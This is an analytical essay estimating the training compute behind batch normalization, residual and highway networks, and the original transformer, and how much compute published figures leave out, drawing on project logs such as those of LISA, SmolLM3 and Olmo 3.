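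For the main experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a variant of Google's Inception network on ImageNet, using a large distributed system at Google. They don't report the number of machines or the running time, but they report how many training steps each version of the network needed to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy, the best the original achieved.

Converting steps into FLOP takes two more numbers. The original Inception network, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*, needs 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, and the variant costs about 30% more, or roughly 1.95 billion. Each step processed 32 images. For the network without batch normalization, the total is:

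1.95 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 32 × 31.0 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

| Version | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | FLOP to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception variant | 31.0 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 5.0 × 10^18 | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 7.9 × 10^17 | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 1.0 × 10^18 | 74.8% |

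This conversion may be wrong because it assumes that one step means one batch of 32 images, and a distributed system might combine several batches into a step. If the assumption is right, the original network went through ImageNet about 800 times, compared with 90 for AlexNet. That number is plausible because Szegedy and colleagues lowered the learning rate by only 4% every eight epochs. On that schedule the rate takes about 136 epochs to halve, so they must have expected very long runs.

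The paper's best-known figure is a 14-fold speed-up, from 31 million training steps to 2.1 million. Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came from changes that Ioffe and Szegedy made at the same time. They raised the learning rate, lowered it faster during training, removed dropout, weakened the penalty on large weights, shuffled the images more thoroughly and distorted them less. Batch normalization was still essential to the full speed-up, because some of these changes depended on it. When the original network trained at five times its usual learning rate, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them. Better shuffling, on the other hand, raised accuracy by about one percentage point and might have helped the original network too.

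Demonstrating the saving took far more compute than training the faster network. The original network had to train for all 31 million steps to show how much time the new one saved. Ioffe and Szegedy also trained six normalized networks for about 6 million steps each and averaged their predictions, which reduced the top-5 error on ImageNet's test images to 4.82%, a record at the time. Together with the runs in the table, that makes at least 88 million steps, or about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 40 times the compute that the fastest version needed to reach 72.2% accuracy.

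The work may not have needed Google's distributed system. Szegedy and colleagues had trained the original Inception on CPUs, but estimated that a "few high-end GPUs" could do it within a week. OpenAI lists the Tesla K40, an Nvidia research card, at 4.2 TFLOP/s. At a third of that speed, one K40 would need about 97 days to bring the variant to 72.2% accuracy without batch normalization, and a little under a week with the full new recipe.

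### The explanation that didn't hold up

Ioffe and Szegedy designed their MNIST test partly to show that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift, and the steadier inputs seemed to confirm it. Three years later, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether this reduction explains why batch normalization helps. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, adding random noise after each batch normalization layer, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. This made the inputs to the next layer less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one without noise, and much better than the one without batch normalization.

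Santurkar and colleagues then measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated, which is closer to the original argument. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. They proposed instead that it smooths the error surface. The gradient in a normalized network changes more gradually from point to point, so training can take larger steps. Other ways of rescaling the sums had a similar effect even when they didn't stabilize the inputs. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) also notes that nobody had rigorously shown that the method works by reducing covariate shift, and suggests that it may help partly by separating the length of the weight vector from its direction.

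The toy experiment correctly showed that batch normalization speeds up training, although the explanation drawn from it was wrong. The method was still useful, and by 2018, according to Santurkar and colleagues, most deep learning models used it by default.

### Why deeper networks got worse

Batch normalization and better choices of starting weights made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, which exposed another problem. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network did worse both on new images and on the images it had trained on, which rules out overfitting as the cause.

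This result, which He and colleagues called the degradation problem, is odd because a deeper network should always be able to match a shallower one. It could copy the shallow network's 20 layers and have the other 36 pass their input along unchanged. The training method failed to find such a solution, apparently because a stack of ordinary layers has trouble learning to leave its input unchanged.

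A residual connection makes doing nothing easy. It carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is usually two or three layers. If a block does best by leaving x unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F toward zero. If a small correction would help, F only has to learn that correction. The addition introduces no new parameters and almost no extra operations, so a plain network and a residual network (ResNet) of the same size take nearly the same compute to train, which makes comparisons between them unusually fair.

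The connection also helps the backward pass. Each block passes the gradient back both through F and straight through the addition, so the gradient from the last layer can reach the first without shrinking. But Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients explained the degradation they had seen, because their plain networks used batch normalization and had gradients of a healthy size. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not establish the cause. Tripling the number of training steps didn't remove the problem.

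### The same result on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

With residual connections, adding layers reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. A 110-layer network without residual connections had an error above 60%. A ResNet with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, but its error on new images was 7.93%, probably because it was too large for such a small data set.

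ImageNet showed the same pattern. The table gives top-1 error.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Kaiming He and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks on two GPUs for 64,000 steps of 128 images. The layer sizes imply about 41 million multiply-adds per image for the 20-layer network and 125 million for the 56-layer network. Training takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP for the 20-layer network and 6.2 × 10^15 for the 56-layer network. Training both depths with and without residual connections takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or 3% of AlexNet's main training run.

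Training the four networks in the ImageNet table took about 10^19 FLOP if all four ran for the maximum number of steps, around 600 times as much as the four CIFAR-10 networks. Their forward passes take 1.8 or 3.6 billion multiply-adds, and He and colleagues trained their ImageNet models for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images. On both datasets, plain networks got worse with depth and residual networks got better. The ImageNet runs added evidence that this also holds for larger images, and measured the gain on a task the field cared about.

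The deepest ImageNet model, ResNet-152, took about as much compute as those four runs combined:

11.3 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 600,000 × 256 ≈ 1.04 × 10^19 FLOP ≈ 0.12 petaflop/s-days

The 11.3 billion "FLOPs" that the ResNet paper reports for ResNet-152 are multiply-adds. OpenAI assumed 128 epochs and got nearly the same total, 0.117 petaflop/s-days. Its two estimates for VGG, a leading image network from the year before, are 0.098 and 0.12 petaflop/s-days. ResNet-152 was about eight times deeper than VGG but needed fewer operations per image, so the extra depth didn't require more compute.

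The paper reports nine networks of different designs on ImageNet. If each trained for the full 600,000 steps, training them took about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The longer run that tested for degradation would add another 10^19 FLOP if it used the 34-layer network. He and colleagues also trained further networks for several contests in locating objects and for their winning classification entry, which averaged six models and had a top-5 error of 3.57%.

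"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" used a three-layer block that needed less compute for its deeper networks, because the researchers were worried about training time.

### What the follow-up paper adds

The 2015 paper gives no GPU count or running time for the ImageNet classification runs. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), published by the same team a few months later, reports that a 200-layer ResNet took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs. ResNet-200 has 16 more blocks than ResNet-152, which add about 3.5 billion multiply-adds per image. If both networks trained for the same number of epochs on the same cards, ResNet-152 would have taken about 16 days on eight GPUs, or more than four months on one.

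A CIFAR-10 network with 1,001 layers took 27 hours to train on two GPUs. An operation count gives about 7 × 10^16 FLOP for that run, so each GPU averaged less than 0.4 TFLOP/s. OpenAI puts typical GPUs of the period at 5 to 10 TFLOP/s, so this very thin, very deep network evidently used less than a tenth of the hardware's peak. Assuming the usual one third of peak would greatly underestimate the running time. At the measured speed, one GPU would need about 12 hours to train the four small CIFAR-10 networks.

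The follow-up paper also tested whether the connection has to pass x along unchanged. Using a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each design, He and colleagues changed the shortcut in several ways:

| Shortcut | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged input (original) | 6.61% |
| Learned gate on the shortcut only, best setting | 6.91% |
| Learned gates on both routes, best setting | 8.70% |
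| Small convolution | 12.22% |
| Both routes multiplied by 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Dropout on the shortcut | Above 20% |

Halving the signal in each of the network's 54 blocks multiplies it by 0.5^54, which is less than 10^−16, so almost nothing gets through by the direct route. The small convolution's failure is more surprising, because it could have learned to pass the input along unchanged, and in the 34-layer ImageNet network of 2015 it had done slightly better than the plain shortcut. Its harm became clear only in a much deeper network, though training that network on tiny images was enough to show it.

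The table is based on 11 configurations, some of them variants that failed outright. At five runs each, they come to about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 7% of the compute for one ResNet-152 run. Kaiming He and colleagues started to repeat the shortcut tests on ImageNet and saw the same difficulties, but stopped most of the runs early because of limited resources.

### Highway networks got there with less

Seven months before the ResNet paper, a group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA had published a closely related idea in a short workshop paper, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015). Its lead author is Rupesh Srivastava, not the Nitish Srivastava who worked on dropout. A highway layer calculates:

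y = H(x) × T(x) + x × (1 − T(x))

H is an ordinary layer, and T is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set for each input. The layer passes x along almost unchanged when T is near 0 and behaves like an ordinary layer when T is near 1. The design is adapted from long short-term memory, a 1990s network for sequences that uses gates to preserve information over many steps. Most gates start near 0, so even a very deep network begins training by copying its input from layer to layer.

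The full version, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), compares plain and highway networks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST. Each layer had only 50 neurons in the highway networks and 71 in the plain ones, or about 5,000 parameters in both. Plain networks got much worse beyond 20 layers. The 100-layer highway network reached a training error more than a hundred times lower than a plain network of similar size.

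Tuning accounted for most of the runs. Srivastava and colleagues tried 100 random settings, apparently for each network type and depth, which would make 800 runs. They don't state the number of epochs, but even at 400, a generous estimate, the whole search would have taken about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or 6% of AlexNet's main training run. The group used K40 cards donated by Nvidia. It also trained highway networks on CIFAR-10, where a 19-layer version reached an error of 7.54%, better than the 20-layer ResNet but with more than eight times as many parameters.

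Experiments on MNIST could show that very deep networks were able to learn, but they were a poor test of whether depth was useful. Srivastava and colleagues switched off one layer at a time in a 50-layer network trained on MNIST and found that about 60% of the layers contributed almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of photographs, removing any of the first 40 or so layers made performance noticeably worse.

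Srivastava and colleagues reported no ImageNet results for highway networks. Kaiming He and colleagues, who described that work as concurrent with their own, objected that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers and that a gate can close and block the direct route. Their later tests favored the simpler shortcut, as the 8.70% result for gates on both routes shows. Although they were testing a rival design, they searched for the gates' best starting value, and the gates that did best stayed closest to passing x unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues argued that gates have the advantage of letting a network send different inputs through different layers, and they observed trained networks doing so.

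ResNets were an improvement because they removed the gates, along with their parameters and the need to tune them. But earlier experiments, using about a thousandth of the compute of He and colleagues' ImageNet runs, had already produced the central observation that very deep networks train well if each layer can easily pass on its input.

### Which of them could one GPU have found?

The table converts the main experiments into running time on one K40 at a third of its peak speed.

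| Experiment | FLOP | Time on one K40 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam: CIFAR-10 network, one run | 6 × 10^14 | 8 minutes |
| Batch normalization: both MNIST networks | 3.6 × 10^12 | 3 seconds |
| Batch normalization: ImageNet to 72.2%, fastest version | 7.9 × 10^17 | 7 days |
| Batch normalization: ImageNet to 72.2%, original network | 1.2 × 10^19 | 97 days |
| Highway networks: full MNIST search | 3 × 10^16 | 6 hours |
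| Residual connections: four CIFAR-10 networks | 1.6 × 10^16 | 3 hours |
| Residual connections: four ImageNet networks | 1 × 10^19 | 83 days |
| ResNet-152 | 1 × 10^19 | 87 days |

The follow-up paper's 27-hour run shows that the times for the smallest and thinnest networks are too short, but even if they were ten times longer, most would still be a few days or less.

Someone with one GPU could have invented Adam and run every experiment in the paper, including a thorough search of the settings. Faster hardware would have saved perhaps a few days.

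A researcher with one K40 could also have tested the idea of batch normalization, since its effect shows up on MNIST in a network that barely needs a GPU. CIFAR-10 would have provided better evidence with a modest amount of compute, and Santurkar and colleagues later used it to show a large gain in training speed. The ImageNet record would have been impractical, because training six networks for 6 million steps each would have taken almost four months on one K40. A single comparison on ImageNet might have been feasible, since the network with batch normalization takes a week to train and the researcher could have stopped the one without it after a few weeks, when it was already far behind. That would have shown a large speed-up without establishing that it was 14-fold.

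One GPU was enough to show in half a day that very deep networks were hard to train and that residual connections helped. The highway network experiments support this, because the same problem and a similar solution appeared in networks small enough to train on any research GPU. ResNet-152 needed more than one GPU. Without it, the evidence would have been limited to small images, on which a 110-layer network beat a 20-layer one by about two percentage points.

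These running times are for a researcher who already knew which comparison to make. In 2015, someone with a single card would have had to choose among gates, shortcuts, new starting weights and many other proposals for training deep networks, and the half day for residual connections includes only the test that worked.

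## What did the transformer cost?

The largest transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. That run took about 10^19 FLOP, nearly the same as training ResNet-152. A smaller transformer trained for 12 hours and used about twice the compute of AlexNet's main run. It still beat every previously published system at translating English into German. The researchers also ran many experiments that they never reported.

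### Why recurrence slowed training down

Until 2017 the best translation programs used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one token at a time. After each token, the network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which summarizes the sentence so far:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the current token and h_(t−1) is the state after the previous one. The program can't calculate the state for the 30th token until it has the state for the 29th, and the backward pass must also go through the tokens one at a time, in reverse order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, no matter how many calculations the hardware can do at once. A GPU can process many sentences in parallel, but fewer fit into its memory when they are long.

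Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence and kept attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added to recurrent translation networks in 2014. Earlier recurrent translators squeezed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. The 2014 network kept a separate list for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it averaged these lists, giving more weight to the source words most relevant at that point. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, stresses that Vaswani and colleagues did not invent attention. They introduced the transformer, a network that relied on attention alone to relate one word to another.

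### How self-attention works

Self-attention relates the tokens of a single text to one another. In the smaller (base) transformer, a list of 512 numbers, called a vector, represents each token. A self-attention layer updates these vectors in four steps:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value for that token.
2. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens by taking the dot product: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high score means that the other token is relevant.
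3. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values of all the tokens using these weights. The result is the token's new vector.

If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one formula covers steps 2 to 4:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

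Keys in the base model have 64 numbers, so the layer divides each score by 8. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 16, 8 and 0. After the division they are 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first weight would be 0.9997. Softmax is nearly flat in that range, so the backward pass would produce only tiny corrections, much as it does where the tanh function is nearly flat.

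Within a layer, no token's result depends on another's, so a GPU can calculate all of them together as a few large matrix multiplications. The team chose the dot product partly because it can be calculated this way. An older scoring method used a small neural network and needed a similar number of operations in theory, but GPUs already had very fast programs for multiplying matrices, according to *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Transformer*, a Stanford lecture by one of the transformer's inventors.

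The transformer has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. During training, the decoder can also process every position at once, because it is given the correct translation, shifted by one place. A mask sets the attention scores for later words to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and the network can't copy the answer. Once trained, the network still has to produce translations of new sentences one word at a time. The team had originally hoped to produce the whole translation in parallel, but those attempts failed, according to the Stanford lecture.

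Self-attention compares every pair of tokens, so long texts take a lot of computation. For n tokens with vectors of length d, the computation in a self-attention layer grows as n² × d, while in a recurrent layer it grows as n × d². For a sentence of 30 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention therefore takes about one-seventeenth as much computation as a recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and self-attention takes more for longer texts.

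Each layer performs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Because the heads use short vectors, all eight together take about as much compute as one full-sized head. A single head gives each token one weighted average, which blends everything it draws on. With several heads, a network processing "the cat licked the owner's hand" can use one head for information about the cat and another for information about the owner.

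After attention, each token's vector goes through two fully connected layers with rectified units between them. Residual connections carry the input around both parts of the layer. Layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization, rescales the numbers for each token separately. Because attention ignores word order, the network also adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. The team trained the network with Adam and dropout. The transformer directly used three earlier landmark innovations, and estimates of its compute leave out the work that went into developing them.

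### Translation scores and training costs

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer. The base model had six layers in both the encoder and the decoder, had 65 million parameters, and trained for 100,000 steps, or 12 hours. The big model used vectors twice as long, had 213 million parameters, and trained for 300,000 steps, or 3.5 days. The training data contained 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French.

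The table compares these models with earlier systems. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a program's output matches translations by people. GNMT, which Google announced for Google Translate in 2016, was a recurrent network with eight layers and attention, according to *Pandemonium* (2025), a history of the transformer project. ConvS2S used convolutions instead of recurrence. MoE (mixture of experts) sent each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. The costs are the team's own estimates, in FLOP.

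| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost | English–French BLEU | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
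| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Neither Transformer model produced better translations with less compute in both languages, though the results are often summed up that way. In German, the base model beat even the ensembles, with a seventh of the compute of a single GNMT network. The big model scored about another point higher, but it used as much compute as GNMT and more than ConvS2S or MoE. In French, the base model scored worse than every other system in the table, while the big model had the best score with about a sixth of GNMT's compute.

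The transformer saved more compute on French than on German partly because it trained for the same number of steps in both languages. GNMT used six times as much compute for French as for German, and ConvS2S used about 16 times as much.

The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table, but as 41.0 in the text. Either would be a record for a single network, but 41.0 would be slightly below both ensembles.

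Hernandez and Brown instead compared the compute needed to reach equal quality, using points on the transformer's learning curves that Niki Parmar, one of its authors, gave them. On French translation, the big model matched GNMT about 68% of the way through its training, at which point it had used nine times less compute. They also found that the base model needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a recurrent translator from 2014. That figure probably understates the gain, because the transformer's compute was calculated as if its GPUs ran at almost full speed, while the figure for Seq2Seq is OpenAI's estimate of the operations it performed.

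### How many operations did the training take?

Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed and the training time. For the big model:

8 × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 302,400 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The same calculation for 12 hours gives 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base model. "Attention Is All You Need" describes 9.5 TFLOP/s as an estimate of the speed a P100 can sustain. But Barnett's figure of 85 TFLOP/s for the machine implies a peak of 10.6 TFLOP/s per card, so the estimate assumes about 90% of peak, which training programs rarely come near.

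Counting operations avoids this problem. Each step processed about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. The encoder's weights handle only the source tokens, and the decoder's weights mostly the target tokens, so each weight handles about 25,000 tokens per step. The short formula for language models then gives, for the big model:

6 × 213 × 10^6 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

The formula gives 9.8 × 10^17 operations for the base model. It leaves out the comparisons between pairs of tokens, but at 30 tokens per sentence they add only about 1%. This count is 42% of the published figure for the big model and 30% for the base model. OpenAI's estimate of 7.7 × 10^18 for the headline run is about a third of the published figure, consistent with its usual assumption about utilization.

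The published compute figures are therefore closer to a measure of machine time than of arithmetic. Machine time is a reasonable basis for comparing systems, since a researcher has to pay for a GPU whether or not it is busy. But if a recurrent network left much of its hardware idle, it performed far fewer operations than the table lists. The table can't show how much of the transformer's advantage came from needing less arithmetic and how much from keeping the chips busy.

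### Adding up the reported experiments

Each variant in the paper's ablation table changes one or two settings of the English–German base model. The table below groups those runs, adds the two English–French models, and estimates their compute in two ways. One estimate counts operations using each network's number of parameters. The other uses the paper's figure for hardware speed and assumes that every variant of the base model took 12 hours to train. The BLEU scores differ from those above because they come from an older set of test sentences.

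| What changed | Runs | BLEU | FLOP, operation count | FLOP, paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 1 | 25.8 | 9.8 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Number of heads | 4 | 24.9–25.8 | 3.9 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Shorter keys | 2 | 25.1–25.4 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^18 |
| Depth and width | 7 | 23.7–26.2 | 7.6 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Dropout and label smoothing | 4 | 24.6–25.7 | 3.9 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
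| Learned position codes | 1 | 25.7 | 9.8 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Big model | 1 | 26.4 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| English–French, both sizes | 2 | – | 1.1 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Total | 22 | | 3.9 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less certain of the correct word.

The operation count almost exactly matches Barnett's total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Barnett doesn't publish a row-by-row calculation, so may have used a different method. For example, taking a third of the paper's hardware speed would give nearly the same result, 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The larger total of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP comes from assuming that the GPUs ran at almost full speed.

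Both totals leave out the parsing experiments, in which a network works out the grammatical structure of English sentences. Vaswani and colleagues trained one four-layer transformer on about 40,000 sentences and another on about 17 million. They also ran a few tests to choose settings, but they don't report the number of training steps.

At the reported speeds, one machine could have finished all 22 translation runs in 17 days. A single P100 would have needed about four and a half months, mostly because of the ablations and the two big models. But the base model alone set a record in English–German translation, and a single P100 could have trained it in about four days if it processed each batch in smaller portions to fit its memory.

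The ablations show which settings mattered, at least for translation. A model with a single attention head scored 0.9 points lower than the base model, and removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 points. Replacing the sine and cosine pattern with learned position codes made almost no difference. The paper gives only one score for each setting, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

### What the team tried and dropped

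Before the transformer project began, small experiments had shown that attention could work without recurrence. In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit, who later proposed the idea behind the transformer, helped build a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It compared the words of the two sentences through attention and had no recurrent layers. According to *Pandemonium*, it set a record on a standard data set with almost ten times fewer parameters than a recurrent competitor. Uszkoreit wanted to try much more data, but the others on the project preferred to put the system to practical use.

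Uszkoreit then found new collaborators at Google. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first transformers, which Uszkoreit says performed about as well as the best of the other alternatives to recurrent networks. Noam Shazeer later contributed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the sine and cosine position codes.

The team also tried adding convolutions to the network. One proposed name for the design was CargoNet, after its convolution, attention and "recognition" layers. Then the researchers began removing parts to see how much worse the results would get. In NVIDIA's report on a 2024 panel with the authors, Llion Jones recalled that the network had started to improve instead. In a longer version of the quote in *Pandemonium*, he adds that the discarded parts included all the convolutions. The published ablations contain no version with convolutions, so the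 22 runs omit the experiments behind one of the most important design choices.

The team also benefited from tensor2tensor, a Google library for building and training networks that Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez were working on. It already included layer normalization and a schedule that raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, both still fairly new and switched on by default. Gomez later said that these additions, which Kaiser had been experimenting with, were crucial. The paper credits the library with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". A team without it would have had to find these settings itself, which could have taken many more runs.

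The compute behind all this work is undocumented. The paper credits Parmar with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", and *Pandemonium* describes the published ablations as a fraction of the experiments. But neither the paper nor the authors' later recollections give the number of discarded runs, their length or the machines used. It is also unclear whether anyone had to wait for GPUs. The undocumented compute could easily be large. One eight-GPU machine running for a month at a third of its assumed speed would perform about 6.5 × 10^19 operations, more than all the reported translation runs together.

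In an email quoted in *Pandemonium*, Bahdanau described attention, which predates the transformer, as "a nearly obvious idea that was waiting for GPUs to be fast enough" for people to take deep learning research seriously.

### What 2017 showed, and what came later

In June 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" showed that a network without recurrence could set translation records and match GNMT with far less machine time. Its parsing results suggested that the design could handle other language tasks. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, the transformer scored 91.3 out of 100 on parsing, better than several specialized parsers but slightly below the best recurrent one, which scored 91.7.

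The experiments gave some evidence that larger transformers would do better, but only over a narrow range. The largest run used about 23 times as much compute as the smallest, by the operation count. Wider networks scored higher than narrow ones. Adding depth helped up to six layers, but the eight-layer version scored 0.3 points lower than the six-layer one, although a finer measure of its predictions improved slightly. In 2017, this table gave good reason to try a bigger transformer but little basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute.

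That evidence came from later and much larger experiments. Hernandez and Brown cite work from 2020 showing that language models improved smoothly, following a power law, as compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1 405B, a transformer that Meta released in 2024, took about four million times as much compute to train as the big model of 2017. Comparisons of transformers with recurrent networks across a range of sizes also came later.

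Two parts of the design later had to change. The original transformer applied layer normalization after each residual addition, which also rescaled the signal on the direct route around each block. According to the Stanford lecture, this made deeper versions hard to train, so later transformers normalize the input to each block and leave the direct route untouched. The sine and cosine position codes were meant to help the network learn the distance between words, but they didn't work as the team had hoped, and later models replaced them with codes that represent distance more directly. Neither problem had shown up in the 2017 experiments, which used only six layers in each half of the model and mostly short sentences.

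## How much compute do the published figures leave out?

Published figures leave out more than half of the compute in most of the projects with a full record. Total compute ranged from about 1.6 times the final training run to about 2,000 times a single run. The ratio tends to be very large when one run is small enough to repeat, and small when one run takes up much of the budget. AlexNet and the transformer have no such record, but ratios from other projects show how far their totals could exceed the published figures.

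### Compute spent and compute needed

Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, since they leave out unreported runs. They also leave out the earlier work that each paper built on. For example, the transformer depends on residual connections. The nine ImageNet networks in the original ResNet paper took about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, almost exactly as much as the transformer's 22 translation runs, so including them would double the transformer's total. But many other networks use residual connections too, and adding the full amount to each would count the same nine runs repeatedly. Any way of dividing that compute among them would be arbitrary, so it seems better to keep earlier work separate.

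The totals may still overstate how much compute an idea required. Barnett expects that researchers who were short of compute would stop unpromising experiments sooner. The dropout paper's network had already beaten the best hand-designed system with about a third of AlexNet's operations. Finding more unreported runs raises the estimate of how much compute a team used, but it doesn't show that the idea was hard to find, because the team may have wasted some of that compute.

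### One project with 4,789 jobs

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives the most detailed early account. It examines the training logs of Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention, a transformer-based program that analyzes a sentence's grammar and works out who did what to whom. The project won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2018.

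Over 172 days, the developers ran 123 small grid searches, each of which tried every combination of a few settings, for a total of 4,789 training jobs. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which indicates a crash, and the longest lasted nine days. Together the jobs took 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to running nearly 60 GPUs continuously over the whole period.

Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, so the ratio of project to single run is:

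239,942 GPU-hours / 120 GPU-hours ≈ 2,000

At 2019 cloud prices, one run would have cost $52 to $175 and the whole project $103,000 to $350,000.

A paper normally reports more than one run, so the ratio of the project's compute to that of all reported experiments would be lower. Strubell and colleagues estimate that tuning the finished model for a new data set takes 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If the published experiments had used that much, the whole project would have taken 83 times as much compute as they did.

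Some of the 4,789 jobs were probably avoidable. Strubell and colleagues recommend replacing grid searches with random search or with Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. They note that language researchers rarely used either, probably because the common software made them awkward to use.

### Logs from open language models

Newer records come from groups that publish their language models and describe how they built them. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, has the lowest ratio of total pretraining compute to compute for the main run. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the main run took 276,480 GPU-hours and the whole pretraining effort took 437,760, or 1.6 times as much. The rest went to more than 100 ablations and a scaling problem that forced the team to restart the main run. The team already had a working recipe from a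 smaller model, which probably kept the ratio down.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published two such accounts. One of them, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covers a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs and used 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, so the total was 1.7 times what the final runs used.

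The ratio was much higher for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for each stage of training. The stages are, in order, pretraining on general text, mid-training on selected data, fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization (learning to favor the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning (practicing on problems with checkable answers).

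| Stage | All runs, GPU-hours | Final runs, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 299,635 | 21,293 | 14 |
| Preference optimization | 67,269 | 1,947 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 5.6 |

Pretraining has the lowest ratio because its final runs are so large. The 32-billion-parameter model alone took 1.05 million GPU-hours to pretrain, and nobody repeats a run like that dozens of times to tune it. The final preference optimization runs took less than 2,000 GPU-hours in all, so the team could try many versions. The grammar program has a ratio of 2,000 for the same reason, since one GPU could train it in five days.

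The totals exclude 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate synthetic training data on a different type of chip. They also measure machine time rather than the number of calculations performed. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for other GPUs to generate the answers it trained on.

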